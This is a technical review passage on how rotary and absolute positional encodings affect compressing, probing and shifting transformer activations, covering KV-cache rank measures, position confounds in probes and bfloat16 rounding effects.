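If pooling over positions causes the loss, shorter stretches of text should show less of it. A result by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PuzzleKV*, fits this. They cut the cache into pages of 32 tokens and gave each page its own set of 16 directions. On 16,000-token inputs from RULER, a set of 13 synthetic long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored an average of 90.88 with keys compressed before the rotation and 90.40 with keys compressed after it.

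This is plausible because most planes keep nearly the same orientation within a page. With Llama 3.1's base of 500,000, 47 of its 64 planes turn by less than one radian within a page, though the fastest of those 47 would make about 80 full turns over the whole input. However, task scores are less sensitive than reconstruction error, so some loss of accuracy in the keys may not show up in the answers. The results also differ by task. With unrotated keys, the score for retrieving a long identifier improved from 92.0 to 93.8, while the score on one question-answering task fell from 54.6 to 54.0.

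Bocharnikov and colleagues found even less difference with a method that doesn't depend on low rank. Their system, YAKV, keeps every direction and rounds the numbers to about 4 bits. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to retrieve 11 facts from each of 100 long texts, it found 93.36% of them in the setting labelled as rounding before the rotation and 93.73% in the one labelled as rounding after it, a difference of 4 facts in 1,100. Qwen3-4B scored 90.83 and 91.05 on extracting records from text. The gaps are small enough that it makes little difference if the labels are swapped, which they may be, because the paper describes its main system as rounding after the rotation but its main results match the scores labelled as rounding before it.

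Bocharnikov and colleagues credit the random Hadamard transform that YAKV applies before rounding. It mixes the coordinates of each vector so that they all have similar variance, which leaves little structure for the position rotation to disrupt. This may be only part of the explanation, because Ha and colleagues tested TurboQuant, which also mixes coordinates at random before rounding, and it too gave better perplexity on unrotated keys. The choice of metric may also matter, since perplexity reflects small changes in every prediction and a retrieval score changes only when a fact is lost.

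### The study that found a lower rank

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Effectively Compress KV Heads for LLM*, report that RoPE "generally reduces the rank of key cache", the opposite of what the other studies found. They collected keys from 128 texts of 2,048 tokens in LLaMA2-7B and combined all the heads of each layer into one matrix with 262,144 rows and 4,096 columns. Architecture can't explain the conflict, because Mu and colleagues studied the chat version of the same model.

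The two studies use different measures of rank. Mu and colleagues counted the components needed to reach 90% of the variance. Yu and colleagues divided the sum of the largest 25% or 50% of the singular values by the sum of all of them. A singular value is proportional to the square root of the variance in its direction. Taking the square root gives small variances more weight, and it also means that splitting a large variance between two directions increases the sum of the singular values.

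An example with four directions shows how the measures can give conflicting results. Before the rotation, the variances are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first two directions form a fast plane, so the rotation evens out their variances to 0.49 each.

| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Variances | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Components needed for 90% of the variance | 1 | 2 |
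| Square roots of the variances | 0.985, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Share of the top half in the sum of the roots | 84% | 88% |

The rank doubles by the first measure, but by the second the top half of the same vectors' spectrum holds a larger share, which Yu and colleagues would count as a lower rank. The example doesn't prove that this happened in LLaMA2-7B, and a direct test would apply both measures to one set of recorded keys. But it shows that the two findings can differ without either group having made an error. Variance is the right measure of how many numbers a compressed key needs at a given squared error, and by that measure the rotation raises the rank.

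### Patterns by frequency

A rank combines all the planes of a head, so it doesn't show which ones matter most. To find out, a researcher can average the length of the queries and keys in each plane over many tokens. Recordings from before and after the rotation give the same averages, because the rotation preserves these lengths.

Barbero and colleagues measured the lengths in Gemma 7B and found that they are generally much larger in the slowest planes. They suspect these planes carry information about content. The fastest planes stand out in a few heads that attend by position, such as the previous-token heads described earlier.

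Slow planes suit content because they barely turn at short distances. A Gemma 7B head has 256 entries, and its slowest plane turns by about 0.000107 radians per token. If a query and key are aligned in that plane, the plane's contribution to the score falls by only 0.6% over 1,000 tokens, but by 36% over the model's full context of 8,192 tokens. So a head that relies on slow planes should have similar scores with and without rotation for nearby keys, but not necessarily for distant ones. This may be why unrotated scores worked well for selecting tokens in the middle layers of Mu and colleagues' models. The low overlap in layers 0 and 1 would then suggest that heads there use faster planes, though the overlap alone can't confirm it.

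Jonasson examined planes in which queries and keys have unusually large entries, which other researchers often treat as outliers. The same planes tend to stand out across many layers and heads, a pattern Jonasson calls a rotary offset feature. These features usually occur in planes that rotate less than one full turn over the model's context. In Llama-2-7B, which has a context of 4,096 tokens, 18 of the 64 planes rotate less than one full turn. Jonasson also derives a minimum angle between the query and the key in these planes.

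A large entry of this kind can give more weight to keys at certain distances, whatever the tokens are. Suppose a plane turns by 0.001 radians per token, and all queries and keys point in the same direction in it before rotation, with lengths in the plane that multiply to 40. With d = 128, the plane adds 3.54 to a token's score with itself and 1.91 to its score with a key 1,000 places back. If everything else is equal, the nearer key gets about five times the weight after softmax. If the plane turned several times over the context, its contribution would peak again at regular intervals. Without the rotation, the plane adds 3.54 to every score in the row. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the plane would have no effect on the weights, even though its entries are the largest in the head.

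*TriAttention* (2026), a method for compressing the cache during long reasoning, starts from a related observation. Before the rotation, the queries and keys of many heads cluster around fixed centers that are far from zero and stay put as the position changes. Replacing each query and key by its center turns the polar formula for the score into a function of distance alone:

s(r) ≈ (1/√d) Σ c_q c_k cos(rθ + φ_q − φ_k),

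where c_q and c_k are the lengths of the two centers in a plane and φ_q and φ_k are their angles. A researcher can thus predict which distances a head prefers from two average vectors, without looking at any particular pair of tokens. The pre-rotation recording is necessary here. After the rotation, the vectors in a fast plane spread around a circle, and their average is close to zero.

*Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes the extreme case. Some heads concentrate their attention on one fixed offset, which appears as a diagonal line, or slash, in a plot of the attention weights. In these heads the pre-rotation queries are nearly rank one, and so are the keys, so each set lies close to a single line through the origin. The medium and fast planes produce most of the slash pattern. If all keys are nearly equal, recomputing attention offline without the rotation spreads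 it almost evenly, while the model's actual attention forms a sharp diagonal, as in the idealized previous-token head.

These heads also show that the rank of a set of keys can differ greatly before and after the rotation. Before it, a set of identical keys has rank one. After it, the copies together span all 128 dimensions if the shared key has a nonzero component in each of 64 planes and each plane turns at its own speed. A researcher who saw only the rotated keys might wrongly conclude that the head's content is varied.

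### Large components and useful ones

These measurements describe how vectors are arranged, but not which parts of the arrangement the model uses. The size of a part is a poor indicator of whether the model uses it, as the plane with the constant term showed.

A change in a key alters an attention score only to the extent that the query has a component along the same direction, so a direction with large variance among the keys can still have no effect on the scores. One version of Ha and colleagues' method therefore weights each direction by the variance of the keys multiplied by the mean square of the queries along it. At low bit rates, ranking by key variance alone generally gave better perplexity, while the weighted ranking did better on LongBench. Even the weighted ranking measures only how much the scores could change, not whether the changed attention would copy different information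 or whether later layers would use it.

It is also a mistake to dismiss directions because their variance is small. Wang and colleagues tested page-by-page compression, and also compressed nearly the whole text with a single set of directions per head, keeping 76 to 78 out of 128 for the rotated keys and as many for the values. One RULER task hides a single fact in highly repetitive filler. At 16,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved it every time with the full cache. It scored 98.8% with page-by-page compression and zero with the single set of directions, though the two methods used about the same storage. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the repeated filler dominating the variance, which led the compression to keep the directions that described the filler and discard those needed for the fact.

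## Probing for content when position is mixed in

A researcher can train a probe to test recorded vectors for a property, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence. But if subjects tend to come early in the sentence, the probe can get most answers right from position alone.

### How position passes for content

Suppose a sample contains 2,000 nouns, half subjects and half objects, and every noun is either the second or fifth token of its sentence.

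| | Second token | Fifth token |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 900 | 100 |
| Objects | 100 | 900 |

Suppose the recorded vectors contain the token's position but nothing about grammar, and a probe labels the second token of each sentence "subject" and the fifth "object" with 90% accuracy. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't reveal that it relies on position, because subjects come early in those too.

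Probes can read position from real activations. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) trained a linear probe to identify a token's position in BERT and RoBERTa, two text-encoding models with APE. The probe was almost perfect in the lowest three layers and less accurate in higher ones. The paper also linked position to a few entries that are extremely large in nearly every vector. Setting these entries to zero made the vectors slightly more accurate for telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, with accuracy rising from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa. Some of that gain may come from choosing the best layer and threshold again after the change.

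In a RoPE model, keys recorded before the rotation still contain positional information, because it also reaches them through earlier layers. Ruscio and colleagues replaced the embedding of the opening marker token in Llama-3.2-3B, which removed only 40% of the absolute-position signal that the residual stream contributes to attention at early positions.

### One probe for every position

The rotation can also make a probe fail when the content is there. A linear probe multiplies the entries of a key k by fixed weights w and adds up the results. If the weights w work on pre-rotation keys, then the weights Rₙw work equally well on post-rotation keys at position n, because

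(Rₙw)ᵀ(Rₙk) = wᵀk.

A linear probe can therefore work at any single position, but each position needs different weights. A pooled probe, trained on keys from all positions at once, has to use the same weights at every position.

Suppose that keys in one plane rotate by a quarter-turn per token, and that before the rotation every subject has the key (1, 0) and every object has (−1, 0). The sign of the first entry distinguishes subjects from objects before the rotation but not after it, because the rotated entry also depends on the token's position.

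| Position | Subject's key | Object's key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |

The vector (1, 0) now belongs to both a subject at position 0 and an object at position 2. If both kinds of noun are equally common at all four positions, no pooled probe, linear or nonlinear, can beat chance on this plane. A real key has other planes, and a nonlinear probe might infer the position from those and correct for it.

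Averaging over positions weakens the difference between the two classes much less in slow planes. For keys with 128 entries, a base of 10,000 and texts of 1,024 tokens, the averaged difference keeps more than 99.9% of its original length in the slowest plane and less than a thousandth in the fastest. The same averaging causes the larger compression error that Krishnan and Schulz measured for rotated keys.

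If a pooled linear probe succeeds on pre-rotation keys but fails on post-rotation keys, the property probably sits mainly in planes that rotate a lot over the sampled positions. The property is still recoverable, because anyone who knows the position can reverse the rotation. The attention head may also still be able to use it. The head compares each key with a query that has also been rotated, so at any fixed offset it reads the same direction of the original key at every position. A pooled probe can't do this because it applies the same weights to the rotated keys at every position.

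A researcher can check this explanation by rotating each key back by the angles for its position before pooling, or by training a separate probe for each position. Separate probes can't use differences in position to predict the label, but they need many texts because each text supplies only one key per position. Their accuracy can also be misleading when one class is more common. In the noun example, a probe trained only on the second tokens would be right 90% of the time by always answering "subject." The AUROC, which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen subject above a randomly chosen object, is a better measure because guessing gives 0.5 however unequal the classes are.

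### Matching on position

A researcher who wants a single probe can match the sample by keeping equal numbers of subjects and objects at each position. In the noun example, this leaves 100 nouns in each cell, and a probe that uses only position is right half the time. The training set needs matching too, because a probe trained on unmatched data may learn the position rule and then fail the matched test even though the vectors encode grammatical role.

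Matching discards 1,600 of the 2,000 nouns here, and a smaller training set can itself reduce accuracy. *Fresh in memory* (2025), which probes activations for how recently a model saw something in training, controls for this by comparing its balanced samples with random samples of the same size. Balancing on seven statistics of the model's output scores reduced the probe's accuracy more than random cutting did at only two of the last ten tokens.

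Synthetic texts avoid this loss if the researcher assigns content to positions at random. They also make it easy to probe for position and content in the same vectors. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) gave small language models lists of 20 boxes, each paired with an object. In a model with RoPE in every layer, linear probes identified a box's position in the list 94.8% of the time and its object 99.0%. In a model that used RoPE only in layers with a short attention window, the figures were 82.7% and 99.4%. If the object probe had relied heavily on position, its accuracy should have fallen too.

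Tokens with the same position number aren't always comparable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) warns that the third token from the end of a prompt is a different kind of token in Llama than in Gemma, because Llama's chat template puts a longer header before the reply. A comparison across models should match tokens by their role in the template.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task, where each word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. The probe can succeed on this task only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

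A probe can be highly selective without using any grammatical information. In the noun example, a vector that contains only position gives 90% accuracy on the real labels and about 50% on random word labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property, but the example shows that this inference isn't safe. The control labels have to depend on position to detect a position confound.

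In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) recorded a model's hidden states while it reasoned step by step, copied each state into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state by whether that answer was right. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, a linear probe on layer 29 predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks. But states from early in the reasoning produced right answers more often, so the probe could have been estimating position and predicting the label from that. Mehrafarin and Konstas built controls for this possibility.

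| Labels | How they were assigned | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Real | By the outcome of copying the state | 0.836 |
| Origin control | One random label for all states at the same position | 0.615 |
| Within-position control | Real labels shuffled among states at the same position | 0.552 |

The within-position control is the more relevant of the two because it keeps each position's true success rate and leaves the probe nothing but position to use. Position alone gives about 0.55, so most of the real probe's success must come from something else. The origin control shows how well a linear probe can separate positions when the labels are arbitrary. A stricter test would calculate the AUROC separately at each position, so that position couldn't contribute to the score.

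*Refit the Probe* (2026) trains control probes on labels shuffled between whole sequences, so each label keeps its position but is paired with a different input. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes reached about 24% accuracy, which is what position alone allows, while probes trained on the real labels reached 100%.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, which makes the task a poor comparison for a language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the vectors came from a network with random weights, so it depends on the vectors as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang meant it to measure the probe alone. This dependence is less of a problem for position-based labels, because the researcher wants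 to know how much the vectors reveal about position.

An even simpler baseline predicts the label from the position number and uses no activations. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) runs a similar test on a trained decoder by masking all the brain recordings and leaving only position. It warns that the decoder was never trained on fully masked input. A score near zero is therefore informative only if the decoder's output still varies with position.

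### Untrained networks and inserted newlines

Probing a copy of the network with random weights shows how much of a result needs no training. Sanghavi (2026) did this in *From Edges to Depth* with a vision transformer, which cuts each image into 196 patches and treats them as tokens. A linear probe predicted how far the objects in each patch of an indoor photograph were from the camera. With random weights, its average error was about 0.107, on a scale where 1 is ten metres. With trained weights, the best error was 0.0875. Sanghavi reports a 23% improvement, but these two figures give 18%.

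Sanghavi suggests that the random network probably succeeds because the bottom of an indoor photograph usually shows something closer than the top does, and even a random network passes on the positional encoding. But random weights also pass on image content. Probes for object outlines, which Sanghavi says don't depend on a patch's place in the image, reached an average precision of about 0.60 on the random network, compared with about a third for guessing. The error of 0.107 therefore can't be attributed to position alone. Predicting depth from just the patch's row and column would separate the effects of position and content.

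The untrained baseline for a language model contains some positional information even without a positional encoding, because the causal mask introduces it, as Chi and colleagues showed.

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, changed the positions of the probed tokens instead. They probed the vectors of a question that followed a passage to test whether LLaMA 2 models had encoded a fact from the passage. To check whether position affected the results, they used passages that all gave the same password and inserted zero to three newline characters before the question. They then used a probe on LLaMA 2 Chat 7B to predict the number of newlines. It did little better than guessing, especially in the higher layers, and they concluded that positional encoding has minimal impact on their results.

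The test covers only very small shifts. Moving a question by three places leaves the offsets within it unchanged, so a RoPE model's activations should barely change. ChatGPT wrote the passages, and their lengths probably differ by far more than three tokens. If the passages of one class were usually 50 tokens longer, a probe might still detect the difference. A stronger test would add enough filler to make the question's position independent of the class, then check whether the original probe still works.

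### Subtracting the average at each position

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the vector at position t of text c into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t).

Here μ is the average vector over all texts and positions. The position part, pos(t), is the average over all texts at position t, minus μ. The context part, ctx(c), is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains, and Song and Zhong found that it is "not negligible" and contains information about individual tokens. Subtracting the average at position t, μ + pos(t), from every vector at that position before training a probe removes the average effect of position.

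To measure the size of the position part, they divided its largest singular value by the largest singular value of all the vectors after subtracting μ. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, this ratio averaged 0.84 over the layers of GPT-2, which uses APE, and 0.14 over those of Llama 2, which uses RoPE. The difference is consistent with RoPE adding nothing directly to the residual stream, but the models also differ in many other ways. In Llama 2 the ratio also depended on the texts, and was 0.07 on Wikipedia articles and 0.21 on computer code.

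One objection to the decomposition is that the averages may contain content too, because texts don't have the same content at every position. In the noun example, suppose one entry of the vector is 1 for subjects and 0 for objects, whatever their position. Its average is 0.9 at the second token and 0.1 at the fifth. The decomposition would attribute 64% of the entry's variance to position, although the entry encodes only grammar.

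The size of the position part is thus a poor measure of how much position a vector encodes. Subtracting that part does less harm to a probe, because every token at a given position loses the same amount and the differences between those tokens stay the same. In the example, subjects end up at 0.1 or 0.9 and objects at −0.9 or −0.1, so the sign still separates them perfectly. If the entry had encoded only position, the subtraction would have left zero everywhere. The probe does lose any content that all texts share at a position.

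A researcher can reduce this loss by estimating the averages from inputs whose content doesn't depend on position, such as passages that start at random points in longer texts. Song and Zhong also tried sequences of random tokens on the language model BLOOM, and the position part kept its smooth, low-rank shape. *INSID3* (2026) introduced a similar method for images. According to *DINO-KNN* (2026), the method feeds a random-noise image to the vision transformer DINOv3, finds the main directions along which the patch vectors vary, and removes those directions from the vectors of real images. *INSID3* reports much better matching of object parts between images, with the semantic structure intact. The same step barely helped DINOv2.

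*What DINO saw* (2026) notes that DINOv2 learned its position vectors, while DINOv3 uses RoPE, ostensibly to keep position out of its features. DINOv3 nevertheless has the stronger position signal, which suggests that RoPE did not keep position out. A position signal also appears in electron microscope images, where no part of the image tends to hold a particular kind of content. *AutoRASOR* (2026) averaged over 45 of these images and found that patches near the edge resembled one another, more strongly in later layers.

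Removing whole directions is riskier than subtracting an average, because any content along those directions is removed too. In GPT-2 the position and context parts are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of about 0.05, but in Llama 2 it is 0.19 on web text and 0.32 on Wikipedia. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) checks this kind of removal by removing random directions that account for the same share of the variance, and by repeating the removal with the vectors assigned to the wrong items. For position averages, the second check would mean subtracting the average for a different position.

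Subtracting the average key at each position also doesn't undo RoPE. The average rotated key at position n is Rₙ times the average unrotated key there, so the remainder is still rotated by Rₙ. A pooled linear probe has the same difficulty as before.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, applied Song and Zhong's averages to queries and keys recorded in small language models, then recomputed the attention scores without the position part. In a model with RoPE, this sharply lowered the unusually high scores of the first few tokens and flattened the decline of scores with distance. Much of the apparent effect of the rotation may therefore depend on positional information already present in the vectors.

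How much a position average leaves out depends on the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the direction in which the residual stream varies most and replaces each token's value along it with an average. In Llama-3.1-8B, one overall average raised the prediction loss from 2.600 to 4.610, but the average at the token's own position left it at 2.600. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the loss rose from 2.578 to 8.443 with the overall average and to 4.437 with the position average, so differences between texts at the same position along this direction affect Qwen's predictions a great deal.

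### Readable but perhaps unused

Even a probe that passes all these tests shows only that someone with labelled examples can read the property from the vectors. The probe learns its weights from those labels, separately from the model, so the model's later layers may not use the direction that the probe uses.

Sanghavi tried to go further by removing the one direction that the depth probe uses, and the probe's error rose by 49% to 165%. The error was bound to rise because the probe had lost its only input, so this result doesn't show whether the network uses depth. Testing that would require measuring how well the network classifies images with the direction removed.

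In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe's estimates of how many brackets were open at each point had a correlation of 0.67 with the true number. On the harder versions of the task, removing the directions the probe used did not reduce the models' accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to the bracket it had to match reduced accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 0.014.

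The model may still use depth. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the queries and keys instead of the residual stream, they found that the depth and distance directions help determine where the second layer attends. A model can also represent the same property in several directions, so removing the one that a probe found may leave the others in use.

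## Changing positions without removing them

A probe can find position in a vector even if the model never uses it there. A more direct way to test whether the model uses position is to change the position numbers or the order of the tokens and see how the model responds. The positional encoding stays on, so each layer still does the computation it learned in training.

### Adding a constant to every position

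The mildest change is to add the same number to every position while keeping the text the same. By the algebra described earlier, this should have no effect on a RoPE model but change the attention scores of an APE model.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on eight pretrained models, four with APE (two GPT-2 and two GPT-Neo models) and four with RoPE (three Pythia models and SmolLM2). The models read sequences of 512 tokens, first at positions 0 to 511 and then with every position raised by 16, 64 or 256. There were four kinds of text: Python code, nested brackets, and solutions to number puzzles from two search methods. That makes 96 combinations of model, shift and text, 48 for each encoding.

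| | APE | RoPE |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in a first-layer attention score, as a multiple of the largest score | 0.42 to 1.19 | at most 0.0000062 |
| Top predictions that changed | 14.0% to 87.4% | at most 0.038% |

The RoPE changes are rounding errors. The largest change across all layers was 0.0032 in 32-bit arithmetic, about the same as the difference between the 32-bit and 64-bit results without any shift. In 64-bit arithmetic, no change exceeded 4.4 × 10⁻¹². The few predictions that changed were near-ties between two tokens.

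A large change in an APE score doesn't always mean a large change in attention, because adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the softmax output unchanged. The predictions are better evidence. In the mildest APE case, the typical probability of the actual next token fell by 18%, and in the worst case it fell by a factor of about 870.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether shifting positions changes a model's answers. They gave 33 models 3,000 short problems each, such as copying words, adding numbers or looking up a value in a list. Twelve of the models use APE, sixteen use RoPE and five use ALiBi, an encoding that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. They shifted the positions in four ways that occur when software serves a model to users, such as padding at the start of the text. In 32-bit arithmetic, the shifts changed 40 of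 the 948,000 answers from the RoPE and ALiBi models. Raising every position by 256 lowered the APE models' accuracy by 13 to 52 percentage points.

RoPE models are still sensitive to the distances between tokens. In a control, the first part of the prompt kept its positions and the rest started later, which increased the distances between the two parts. Accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount in 63 of the 64 combinations of RoPE model and gap size, and by up to 0.44 with a gap of 64 positions. Without this control, a researcher couldn't tell whether a model was invariant or the test was unable to detect a change.

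Small errors can also add up over a long answer. Zhang and colleagues trained two models to solve Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver searches for a way to combine given numbers into a target. They let each model start its search, then raised all positions by 16 and let it continue. The RoPE model's success rate stayed at 0.594, with no change in any individual outcome, while the APE model's success rate fell from 0.527 to about 0.13.

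### Why a shifted text is unfamiliar to an APE model

These losses may not reflect only how much an APE model relies on absolute position. A shifted text may also be a kind of input that was absent from the model's training data, and that alone could hurt its performance.

*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad et al., 2022) found signs of this. Sinha and colleagues shifted the positions of single sentences in four families of models with absolute position embeddings (APEs), then checked whether grammatical sentences still got lower perplexity than ungrammatical ones. All the models did poorly when the marker that opens the input was shifted along with the sentence. Results improved significantly when that marker stayed at its usual position, and improved again when an end-of-sentence marker was added just before the shifted sentence. Sinha and colleagues point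 out that training usually packs many sentences into one window, separated by these markers. The models are therefore used to sentences that start partway through a window, but not to windows whose first positions are missing.

Even with both markers in place, accuracy fell sharply in all model families except RoBERTa. With GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity at a shift of zero.

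The causal mask may explain part of this. As described earlier, a model can estimate a token's position from the number of tokens it can attend to. In a training window where every token can attend to all earlier ones, this count always agrees with the position vector. After a shift of 100, the first token has the position vector of the 101st but can attend only to itself. Sinha and colleagues suspect this kind of mismatch. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so it can't have this conflict, which would help explain why the shift affected it least. However, RoBERTa differs from the other models in many other ways.

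The effect of a shift also varies between prompts. Sinha and colleagues tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on six language tasks, and larger models were more affected. Accuracy fell in most tasks, but many individual prompts got their best accuracy at a shifted position. If a researcher tests only one shift, the result may depend on which one.

Fine-tuning a model at the shifted positions may not solve the problem of unfamiliarity. Sinha and colleagues trained and tested models on three small tasks at shifts of 0, 100, 200 and 300. Models did worse when the training and test shifts differed, as expected, but even when the shifts matched, they did worse than with no shift. The small tasks gave the position vectors few updates, so this may only show that the fine-tuning was too short.

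A shift test on an APE model therefore measures the model's dependence on absolute position together with its difficulty with an unusual input. RoPE models don't have that difficulty, because the rotation gives them no absolute position that could conflict with the mask. But in a RoPE model, keeping the opening marker in place, which helped the APE models, would create a gap like the one in Zhang and colleagues' control.

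### When rounding breaks the invariance

The invariance of RoPE holds in exact arithmetic, but language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two to three significant decimal digits. *When Precision Meets Position* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this limited precision makes the attention weights of LLaMA-2-7B depend slightly on absolute position.

The software rotates queries and keys in 32-bit arithmetic, and the error arises when it then rounds them to bfloat16 for the dot product. The rotated coordinates differ at every position, so they round differently. Suppose a query and a key are both (10, 0) in a plane that turns by 1 radian per token, and the key is one token before the query. Their contribution to the score, before division by √d, should be 54.03 wherever the pair is in the sequence.

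| Positions of key and query | Rounded key | Rounded query | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | (10, 0) | (5.40625, 8.4375) | 54.06 |
| 16 and 17 | (−9.5625, −2.875) | (−2.75, −9.625) | 53.97 |

Wang and colleagues compared attention weights at a shift of 16 with those at other shifts between 0 and 2,000, using 50 texts of 4,096 tokens. The attention weights differed in bfloat16, but the difference disappeared when the same model used 32-bit arithmetic. The difference was also much smaller in a bfloat16 model with random weights, so the size of the effect depends on what the model learned in training.

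Most of the difference came from the first token of each text. One reason may be that Wang and colleagues measured attention weights instead of scores. If a token has weight w and its score rises by a small amount δ, its weight rises by about w(1 − w)δ. With δ = 0.01, a token with half of the attention gains 0.0025, while one with a weight of 0.0002 gains 0.000002. Trained models often give the first token a large share of the attention, so the same rounding error changes its weight much more than the weights of other tokens.

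Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the other tokens keep the relative property is true only of each token separately. The weights in a row add up to 1, so if the first token's weight rises, the other weights must fall by the same amount in total. This loss is hard to see when it is spread over thousands of tokens. The researchers also measured the first token's scores before softmax and found that the error grew as text length increased from 64 to 8,192 tokens.

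For most short tasks, the effect on answers seems small. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their shift test in bfloat16, the RoPE models stayed within 0.022 of their unshifted accuracy, except for one small model that could barely do the tasks in that format. The ALiBi models lost 0.28 to 0.36 in accuracy at a shift of 1,024. They compute the distance penalty from the key's absolute position, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but causes larger rounding errors as positions increase.

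The effect may be larger in training. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on windows of 128,000 tokens that each held several documents, with a mask that blocked attention between documents. They numbered positions continuously across the window in one version and restarted the numbering at each document in the other. The two versions should be equivalent under RoPE, but restarting the numbering consistently gave better results on long-text tasks. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that bfloat16 makes RoPE act partly as an absolute encoding. Training both versions in 32-bit arithmetic would test this, because the gap should close if they are right.

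Anyone who compares RoPE activations at different positions should run the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic, or at least report how much the activations change when only the precision changes.

### One block of text at 64 positions

In *Short Data, Long Context*, Huber, Chang and colleagues at Meta (2026) used repetition to track positional information through a model. They wanted to explain why a small model can learn from a larger one to handle long texts, even when both see only short documents packed into a long window. They hypothesized that RoPE leaves a trace of position in the larger model's predictions, which the small model learns to imitate.

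"Measuring Transformer Activations With and Without Positional Encoding" tests the effect of changing positions in the larger model, Llama 4 Scout, by repeating a block of 2,048 tokens 64 times to fill a window of 131,072 tokens. It then compares the vectors of the same token, the last one before the end marker, in all 64 copies. The text is identical in each block, so the paper attributes any difference between the copies to RoPE.

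The queries were identical before the rotation and different after it, as expected. The hidden states then differed more with each layer. In the final predictions, the ten most likely tokens were mostly the same in every copy, but their probabilities and order varied.

If the blocks can't attend to one another, exact RoPE can't produce this result. Each copy is then the same text with a constant added to its positions. That shift changes the rotated queries and keys but not their dot products or anything computed from them, so something other than the rotation alone must have separated the copies.

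Huber and colleagues write that the segments don't attend to one another. However, the only place they describe a mask between documents is in their account of how they trained the small model, and they don't mention it in the set-up of this experiment. Without such a mask, later segments could attend to earlier copies, which the model could use to predict the later text. The queries are identical before the rotation, but that doesn't show whether they used such a mask here. First-layer queries depend only on the token itself, so they would be identical with any mask.

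**Attention temperature.** Llama 4 Scout doesn't use RoPE in every layer. Hugging Face (2025), which hosts the model, explains that every fourth layer is a NoPE layer, and that these layers scale their attention to keep it from spreading too thinly over long texts. The source code of vLLM, a program for running language models, gives the rule. In a NoPE layer, it multiplies the query at position p by

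1 + 0.1 · ln(⌊(p + 1)/8192⌋ + 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The factor is 1 for the tokens that Huber and colleagues compared in the first four blocks, 1.069 in the next four, and 1.277 in the last four. Every attention score of those tokens in a NoPE layer grows by the same factor, so later copies concentrate their attention more. This depends on absolute position even with perfect arithmetic and completely separate blocks. The scaling is on by default in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, and in vLLM for windows of more than 32,768 tokens.

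Rounding errors would differ from block to block and could grow through Llama 4 Scout's 48 layers. The model may also magnify them, because a router chooses among 16 feed-forward networks, called experts, for each token, and a tiny error can change the choice when two experts are nearly tied. Huber and colleagues don't state what precision they used or whether the attention scaling was on.

Llama 4 Scout also normalizes queries and keys after the rotation, which is unusual but harmless. The normalization has no learned gains, so it only divides each vector by its size, which the rotation doesn't change.

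The three explanations predict different patterns, partly because this model's RoPE layers divide the text into chunks of 8,192 tokens and attend only within a chunk. Each chunk holds exactly four blocks.

| Cause, if it acts alone | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Attention temperature | All copies identical before the first NoPE layer. After it, copies identical within each group of four. |
| Blocks attending to earlier blocks | Before the first NoPE layer, copies 1, 5, 9 and so on identical, but different from copies 2, 3 and 4. |
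| Rounding | Small differences from the first layer on, which shrink as precision increases. |

Huber and colleagues report that the similarity between copies goes up and down with distance instead of falling steadily. They attribute this to planes that turn at different speeds, but those rotations cancel if the blocks are separate. The temperature factor only rises, so it doesn't explain the ups and downs very naturally either. The experiment would be much easier to interpret in 32-bit arithmetic, with the scaling off and a mask that has been shown to separate the blocks. All 64 copies should then agree almost exactly, and the researcher could restore one feature at a time.

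Huber and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Their broader idea could still be right, since the larger model's predictions did vary with position. But the small model might then be learning from the temperature rule or rounding errors rather than from RoPE.

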